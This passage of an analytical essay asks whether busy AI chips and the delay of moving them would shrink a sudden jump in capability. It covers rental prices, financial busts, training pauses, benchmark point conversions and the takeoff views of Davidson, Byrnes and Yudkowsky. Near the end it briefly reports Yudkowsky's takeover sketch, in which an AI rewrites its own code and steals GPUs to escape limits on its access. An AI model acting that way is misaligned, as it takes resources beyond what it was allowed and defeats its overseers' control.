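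New generations of chips make older ones less attractive. In the spring, the investor Tunguz found that the premium for renting a B200 instead of an H200 had risen from $0.28 to $1.80 an hour, partly because new models needed the B200's larger memory. By late November the premium was about $2.50. But the B200's peak speed is about 2.3 times the H200's, so at $9.07 an hour it costs about $4 per H100e-hour, compared with $6.53 for the H200. That may be why Anthropic gave up 50,000 H200s while, according to McKay, it was taking other surplus capacity from SpaceX.

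Small clusters can be plentiful when large ones are scarce. In late November Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX is one of the main sellers, said that rents were falling for deployments of about 5,000 GPUs or fewer and rising for some tightly connected clusters (EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026)). He has an interest in denying that the market is weak, but the pattern is plausible. Five thousand B200s (about 11,000 H100e) could do the matching run with the tenfold method, but they would take 147 days rather than 90. The full run needs about 82,000 B200s that can work together, and there may be no surplus of clusters that large.

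Location also limits how chips can be used. Chips in Memphis can serve a customer in Singapore, but more slowly than nearby chips, and laws restrict who may use some chips. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, suggests that curbs on Chinese companies' remote access to Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia may leave more capacity for American labs. A lab that rented those chips would find it much easier to use them for customers in the region or separate experiments than to add them to a training run in Indiana.

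### What a bust or a pause would do

A financial crash could release much more spare capacity than any of these sources. By October 2026, lenders were avoiding many neoclouds, which are young companies that mainly rent out AI chips. The Information's *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose* reported investors' fears about neoclouds' debts. Feeley (2026), in *Are the Neoclouds Done?*, argues that neoclouds' chips lose value faster than the companies can repay the loans against them, and expects richer companies to buy what is left at a discount.

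A bust would sharply lower chip rents long before it left many chips idle. Alderson estimates that grid electricity for the roughly 220,000 GPUs that Anthropic rents from SpaceX would cost around $160 million a year, or about 8 cents an hour for each GPU. An owner who has already paid for the chips is better off renting them out at any price that covers electricity, staff and repairs than switching them off. Rents could therefore fall by 90% and most chips would still be running. Some would be idle because their owner had lost the building or because lenders were disputing ownership of the chips in court.

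But the busy chips would be doing less valuable work, so a discoverer could easily outbid their users. At $1 an hour, the matching run would cost $40 million and the full run $400 million.

Labs could also end up with idle chips of their own if demand collapsed. A lab with minimum-payment contracts like Anthropic's would still have to pay for chips it no longer needed to serve customers. If half of the roughly 870,000 H100e that OpenAI used for inference at the end of 2025 became free, OpenAI could do two full runs at once. Full use would then no longer prevent a lab from trying a new method, but a lab in financial trouble might have to lay off the researchers who would have found one. McKay notes a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI was struggling to complete its latest funding round even after cutting the target from $30 billion to $20 billion.

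A pause on training would free chips even if customers kept spending. Under the compute shares assumed earlier for OpenAI in 2025, a ban on final training runs alone would free about 87,000 H100e on average, and a ban on all R&D would free about 870,000. OpenAI would probably use most of these chips to serve customers rather than leave them idle. It could take them back when the pause ended, but would lose some revenue.

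Labs would keep receiving chips during a pause in large training runs, and after a year a lab might have four times as many as before. Researchers who had continued small experiments would also have methods that nobody had tried at scale. If training compute and algorithms had both kept to their usual trends, the first large run after the pause could use five times as much compute as the last run before it, and use it three times as efficiently. Outsiders would see effective compute rise fifteenfold at once, although this would only return AI to its previous trend. The jump would be smaller if the pause also slowed research or limited chip purchases.

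Limits on data centre construction would instead reduce spare capacity. A growing number of Democrats in the US Congress have proposed restrictions on where companies can build data centres, a moratorium on building them, or both. Labs could continue to train models under such a law, but they would receive less new compute, which is the easiest compute to give to a new method.

### A discoverer without a fleet

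A researcher at OpenAI who has found the tenfold method doesn't need to raise money to test it. If managers agree, about three days of chip deliveries would supply the matching run, and the end of the current training run would free chips for the full run.

An outsider would have to pay $200 million to $260 million for the matching run and $2.0 billion to $2.6 billion for the full run, at $5 to $6.53 an hour for an H200. The bill may be larger because big suppliers prefer contracts of at least a year. Renting 18,600 H200s for a year at $5 an hour costs about $815 million, though the outsider could sublet them after the first 90 days. When supply was tight in the spring, SemiAnalysis saw some small labs agree to pay more than 20% of a multi-year contract in advance. A founder with a good reputation might raise a few hundred million dollars based on small experiments, but that takes time and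 requires telling investors something about the method.

The outsider could instead sell the method to a lab that already has the chips, which is much faster if the two can agree on terms. But the lab will want to know how the method works before paying for it, and once it knows, it may be able to use the idea without paying. The outsider could let the lab test a small trained model while keeping the training code secret, but the lab couldn't check that the gain holds at larger scale. The outsider could avoid these problems by joining the lab, since an employee can explain the method and get paid for making it work.

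Licensing the method to several labs would bring in money from each and avoid dependence on a single buyer. Each lab could then use chips from its own deliveries to start its own run, so their improved models might all appear within a few weeks of one another.

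## Whether a delay makes the capability jump smaller

When several labs license the same method, none of them gains a lead, but the best AI in the world still improves suddenly. The fourth premise, that the cost or delay of moving chips prevents or shrinks a capability jump, could therefore be true of one lab's lead and false of the world's best capability. The lead matters mostly to people who worry that one company or country could dominate the rest, while those who worry about having no time to prepare care mostly about how far the best capability rises above its trend.

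### Measuring a jump in points

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out, while the best models without reasoning gained about 6 points a year.

Just before those first reasoning models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest score, at 130. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6. That 6.6-point rise would take more than a year at 6 points a year, or ten months at the 8 points a year that Epoch AI estimated for the period before April 2024. The 90% interval for o1-mini runs from 133 to 138, so the true rise could have been between 3 and 8 points.

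A method that adds 7 points would therefore be about as big a step as the first reasoning models, and would equal half a year of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year. Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year and algorithms have improved about threefold, so 14 points correspond to roughly a fifteenfold rise in effective compute. At that rate, each doubling of effective compute adds 3.6 points, and a 7-point gain requires about a 3.9-fold improvement in efficiency. The tenfold method from the opening example would add about 12 points. This conversion is crude, partly because some of the recent gain came from letting models write longer answers.

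### A seven-point method and a three-month wait

Suppose the best model scores 160, several labs are level, and ordinary progress adds 3.5 points every three months. One lab finds a method worth 7 points. If it could deploy the method at once, the top score would rise to 167. But it needs three months to free chips, adapt its software and train the model, and by then ordinary progress alone would have raised the top score to 163.5.

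| What happens during the three months | Top score at the end | Rise above trend | Largest single step | Discoverer's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The method stays secret | 170.5 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Rivals copy it and release at the same time | 170.5 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| The lab releases a better model every month | 170.5 | 7 | 3.5 | 7 |
| Ordinary research finds a fifth of the gain | 169.1 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
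| The lab saves up twice the usual chips | 174.1 | 10.6 | 10.6 | 10.6 |

If the method stays secret and its gain adds to ordinary progress, outsiders see the same seven-point jump three months later. The lab loses a little research by taking chips from experiments. By the earlier estimate for OpenAI, taking 186,000 H100e from experiments for 90 days would leave its methods 6 or 7% less efficient, equivalent to about a third of a point.

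Copying by rivals reduces the first lab's lead, not the size of the jump. A rival with more spare chips might release first, and the jump would then come sooner. OpenAI's lead shrank in a similar way after it released the full o1 in December 2024. By Epoch AI's scores, o1 was 7.5 points ahead of the best model from any other company. DeepSeek's R1 cut that lead to 3 points in January, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cut it to less than 1 in February, which is within the margin of error. At the end of March, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro went 2 points ahead of o1. OpenAI had lost its lead in under four months, but the overall gain in capability had not shrunk.

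Monthly releases split the rise into three smaller steps. To gain a third of the 7 points after one month and two-thirds after two, the lab would train models with about 41% and 64% of the full run's compute. Each release would raise the top score by at most 3.5 points, including ordinary progress. Outsiders would see progress at three times the usual speed for three months. The three runs together would take about twice the compute of the full run, so a lab short of chips might skip the smaller ones.

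OpenAI's reasoning models followed roughly this pattern. o1-mini, o1, o3 and GPT-5 scored 136.6, 142.7, 147.1 and 150.0 over eleven months, as OpenAI gave the method more compute. When GPT-5 came out, the best model without reasoning, GPT-4.5, was 12 points behind. If OpenAI had kept the method to itself until GPT-5 was ready, and nobody else had found it, outsiders might have seen most of that gap appear in one day. The gains came in stages partly because chips were busy, but also because OpenAI needed time to run experiments and design tasks.

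The test runs that labs usually do before a large run don't make the rise in capability more gradual. If a test run only matches the frontier, outsiders get nothing new from it, and the whole gain comes with the full run. A lab might also keep its intermediate models for its own researchers, in which case it would benefit from each model while everyone else saw a single seven-point jump.

Ordinary research can shrink the jump during a delay, because researchers elsewhere may find smaller improvements that replace part of the new method's gain. The method then adds less to models that already include them. Only better methods can overlap with it in this way, and on the conversion above they account for about 5.7 of the 14 points a year, with the other 8.3 coming from more compute. Even if everything researchers found in three months overlapped with the new method, the jump would shrink by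 only 1.4 points. At that pace, they would need about 15 months to find the equivalent of the whole 7 points, and about two years for the equivalent of a tenfold method.

The wait can also make the jump bigger, because the lab keeps adding chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic's compute spending grows fourfold a year. The 14-point trend already includes normal growth in training runs, so the jump grows only if the lab gives its first large run an unusually large share of its chips. It may well do so, because by then its trials have made it more confident and it can reserve new chips before another team starts using them. Doubling the size of the run would add 3.6 points. If the lab would otherwise have started immediately with half the usual number of chips, it would have gained only 3.4 points, so waiting and then doubling the run would triple the jump.

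### Fast progress without a single leap

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, models AI capability as a smooth function of the effective compute in the largest training run. His median estimate from the model is that it would take about three years to go from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. The blog Astral Codex Ten describes this kind of progress as continuous but very fast.

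Davidson assumes that governments and companies will "wake up" to AI's economic potential once AI could automate 6% of tasks. He assumes the share of the world's AI compute in the largest run then triples every year until one run uses about 10% of a year's supply, which could mean 30% of the world's chips for four months. In the longer *Takeoff speeds report*, he calls the speed of this shift a "wild guess". He roughly estimates that the share grew tenfold every 18 months between 2012 and 2018, but he expected engineering problems to make further growth harder. He could imagine a hundredfold increase in one year, or only a tenfold increase in four.

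In this model, moving compute could make progress sudden. If AI needed only a hundred times as much effective compute to go from performing 20% of tasks to performing all of them, one company might buy most of a chipmaker's annual output and make that whole jump in a single training run. Davidson notes that scaling up training runs before AI becomes very capable would be one way to rule this out, because it would leave no room for such a large increase. This applies the full-use argument to the world's chips rather than to one lab's.

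Training runs still have a good deal of room to grow by Davidson's measure. A run on 186,000 H100e for 90 days uses 0.3 to 0.4% of what the 12 to 16 million H100e running at the end of 2025 could do in a year. A run at his 10% limit would be about thirty times larger and, on the rough conversion above, worth about 18 points without any new method. But using 30% of the world's chips would take 3.6 to 4.8 million H100e, at least twice OpenAI's fleet at the time. No lab could reach that share suddenly without getting other companies' chips, and at Davidson's assumed pace it would take about three years.

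Progress in Davidson's model is smooth because he assumes that capability rises continuously as inputs grow, not because moving chips takes time. The model also excludes new paradigms and most delays, so it cannot show whether busy chips make a jump smaller. Separately, he gives about a 6% chance of a "substantial discontinuity", meaning more than ten years of progress at once. A seven-point method would be worth half a year, far less than that.

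Davidson accepts the argument's first premise, that capability depends on compute, but he doubts that the delay would prevent very fast progress. In a talk at Anthropic in September 2023, he said that having to retrain models from scratch would slow progress but need not stop it. If AI researchers had made algorithms 10,000 times as efficient, a lab could train for one month instead of three and still increase its effective compute by a factor of about 3,300.

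This shortcut is attractive only when the gain is large. A factor of three is worth 5.7 points, so a lab with a seven-point method would lose most of its gain by cutting the run to a month. A 10,000-fold improvement is worth about 48 points, so losing 5.7 of them to get the rest two months sooner may be worthwhile. A lab could also release the one-month model and then train a better one, so the largest gains are the easiest to deliver in stages.

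The effect of a delay also depends on how fast other research is improving methods. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a 10 to 40% chance that AI researchers could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold in less than a year without more hardware. On the ECI conversion, that is about 60 points a year from better methods alone. At that rate, ordinary research could find the equivalent of a seven-point method in six weeks, and after a three-month delay the original discovery might add nothing. The delay would shrink the jump from that discovery, but people outside the labs would still see four years' progress in one year.

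Experiments also need chips, which might keep progress from ever becoming that fast. The usual worry is that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs show what works, and that a lab with a fixed number of chips can run only so many of those. Forethought replies that the largest runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the past ten years, so the world can run fewer such experiments, yet algorithms have not improved more slowly. This is a good reason to doubt that a fixed number of large experiments determines how fast algorithms improve, but it does not show that a lab could do without them, because the world's research effort grew a great deal over the same years.

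### A method that needs few chips

The calculations so far assume that a new method needs a large run. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, argues that language models will never become superintelligent and that a very different kind of AI will. His main evidence is the human brain, whose basic design is specified by a fairly small genome and lets people learn farming, physics and business without being redesigned for each task. He concludes that a fairly simple and powerful learning algorithm must exist, though nobody has found it yet.

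Byrnes guesses that training such an AI to human level would take about one gaming graphics card, or a thousandth of the compute that labs used to train language models in 2022. He expects a training run to take a couple of weeks, and thinks the method could go from seeming irrelevant to superintelligence within two years, after at most 30 person-years of research. If he is right, the first premise is false and the next two hardly matter. Even if all of a lab's large clusters were busy, the discoverer would still have enough chips, as would tens of thousands of other people.

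One objection is that developers would smooth out the rise in capability by scaling up, speeding up and copying weaker versions before anybody reached human level. Byrnes answers that smooth progress requires a bottleneck that people can remove only slowly. The bottleneck would have to let the new AI do impressive things but keep it from superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't think of one that would. Chips already in use are an obvious candidate if the method needs 186,000 of them, but not if it needs one. His answer therefore depends on his guess about compute, which rests largely on his views about what computations the brain performs.

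Cheap training would also remove much of the incentive to release weaker models. Labs today sell each model partly to pay for the next, and these intermediate releases may make progress smoother. Byrnes expects developers who need hardly any compute to feel little pressure to earn revenue, and to spend their time improving the system rather than launching it.

Yudkowsky's version relies less on training taking little compute from the start. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, a critique, attributes to him the assumption that a human-level AI could rewrite its own code and become many orders of magnitude more efficient. In his 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky noted that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, contained little new technology but broke the trend in how well computers played. His sketch of a takeover also includes an AI that steals GPUs. Such an AI wouldn't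 have to wait for managers to agree or for contracts to expire, so he rejects the third premise as well as the first. The AI would still have to become capable enough to steal GPUs before anyone limited its access to them.

### Evidence that would separate these views

Recent results fit Davidson's picture fairly well. From September 2024 to June 2026, every new top score on the ECI came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, the three labs with the largest fleets at the end of 2025. None of the eleven records after o1 raised the top score by more than 3.2 points. A single release that added 20 points would be strong evidence against smooth progress. If a small company had trained that model on a few dozen chips, the release would also refute the first premise.

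Byrnes would not be very troubled by the record, because he expects the new kind of AI to look unimpressive until shortly before it overtakes everything else. That makes his view hard to test in advance. Labs' enormous spending on chips is some evidence against it, since people who think capability depends on compute had a reason to expect such spending that he lacked. But companies might spend just as much on language models while a method that needs less compute remained undiscovered.

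A more direct test would be whether a brain-like system could learn an unfamiliar skill from scratch on one or two chips, and learn it better than a language model could with far more chips. Progress on many such skills would support Byrnes's view even if the system's overall score were poor. If the new systems improved only when researchers gave them much more compute, a shortage of free chips would slow this kind of AI too.

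Byrnes also expects language models to remain useful tools rather than become researchers. If he is wrong, they might find the new paradigm themselves. Byrnes doubts that this would matter much. He may be right about the effect of full compute use, because a method that needed so little compute could run on whatever chips its discoverer already had.

DeepSeek's results fall between the two positions. Its ordinary model, V3, scored 133.1 in December 2024. R1, which DeepSeek made by training V3 further, scored 139.7 less than four weeks later. About 2,300 H100s could have done that further training in a month. So a method can add nearly 7 points with few chips, at least when someone has already done the large training run it builds on.
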